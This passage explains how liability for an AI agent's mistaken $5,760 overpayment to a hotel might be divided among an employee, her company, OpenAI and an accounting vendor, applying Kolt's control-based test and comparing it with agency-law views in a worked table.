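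Kolt would divide liability according to how well each party could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to put the harm right. Evidence of a party's ability to prevent harm would include access to safety tests and the power to change how the agent works. Under agency law, a principal with less control over an agent may also have less liability, so a company could benefit from leaving its agent unsupervised. Kolt's test avoids this problem because the company would still answer for what it could have controlled.

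Dividing liability this way is slow and expensive because the parties would have to combine their logs, hire experts and argue over percentages. That makes little sense for a $640 hotel bill. Kolt's two factors can also point to different parties, since Dana could easily have prevented a mistake that only her employer or OpenAI can afford to repair. As a practical compromise, the employer could compensate any outsider first, then recover a share from the suppliers when the amount justifies the effort.

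### Dividing the cost of the hotel payment

An administrator had approved the accounting connector for recording claims and left "Enable all new actions" on. The vendor later added an action that releases payments. Dana had set the connector to "Never ask" so that the Friday run could work without her. On Tuesday, Lee, who had read the bill correctly, asked the agent to deal with it. The model misread $640.00 as $6,400 and paid the hotel through Dana's login.

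The hotel should return the extra $5,760, but suppose it has gone out of business and the company recovers nothing. The table shows who would bear the loss under each view. The percentages behind the last row are invented, and a court could reasonably choose others.

| Who should answer | Dana | Her company | OpenAI | Accounting vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | $5,760 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
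| The employer | $0 | $5,760 | $0 | $0 |
| The platform | $0 | $0 | $5,760 | $0 |
| Each by degree of control | $0 | $4,320 | $576 | $864 |

In the last row, the company bears 75% because it could have kept payments out of the connector or required a second person to approve them. Its share includes Dana's, since an employer normally absorbs an employee's honest mistakes. The vendor bears 15% for adding a payment action to a connector that customers already used for less dangerous tasks, and OpenAI bears 10% for the misread amount. Lee pays nothing under any of these views because he asked for an ordinary bill to be paid and didn't give the agent a wrong figure.

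The third row is the hardest to defend on these facts because Dana had turned off ChatGPT's default approval prompt. Someone who holds platforms responsible only for their defaults would not blame OpenAI for the missing prompt, and would have to base any case against it on the misread amount alone.

Under current law, the company would probably bear the loss at first, because the money left its account through a valid login. Its contracts with OpenAI and the vendor would mainly determine whether it could recover anything from them. The company might discipline Dana, whose name is on the payment in the accounting system. It should first check OpenAI's logs, which would show that Lee started the run, and its own settings, which would show that an administrator had allowed new actions without review.
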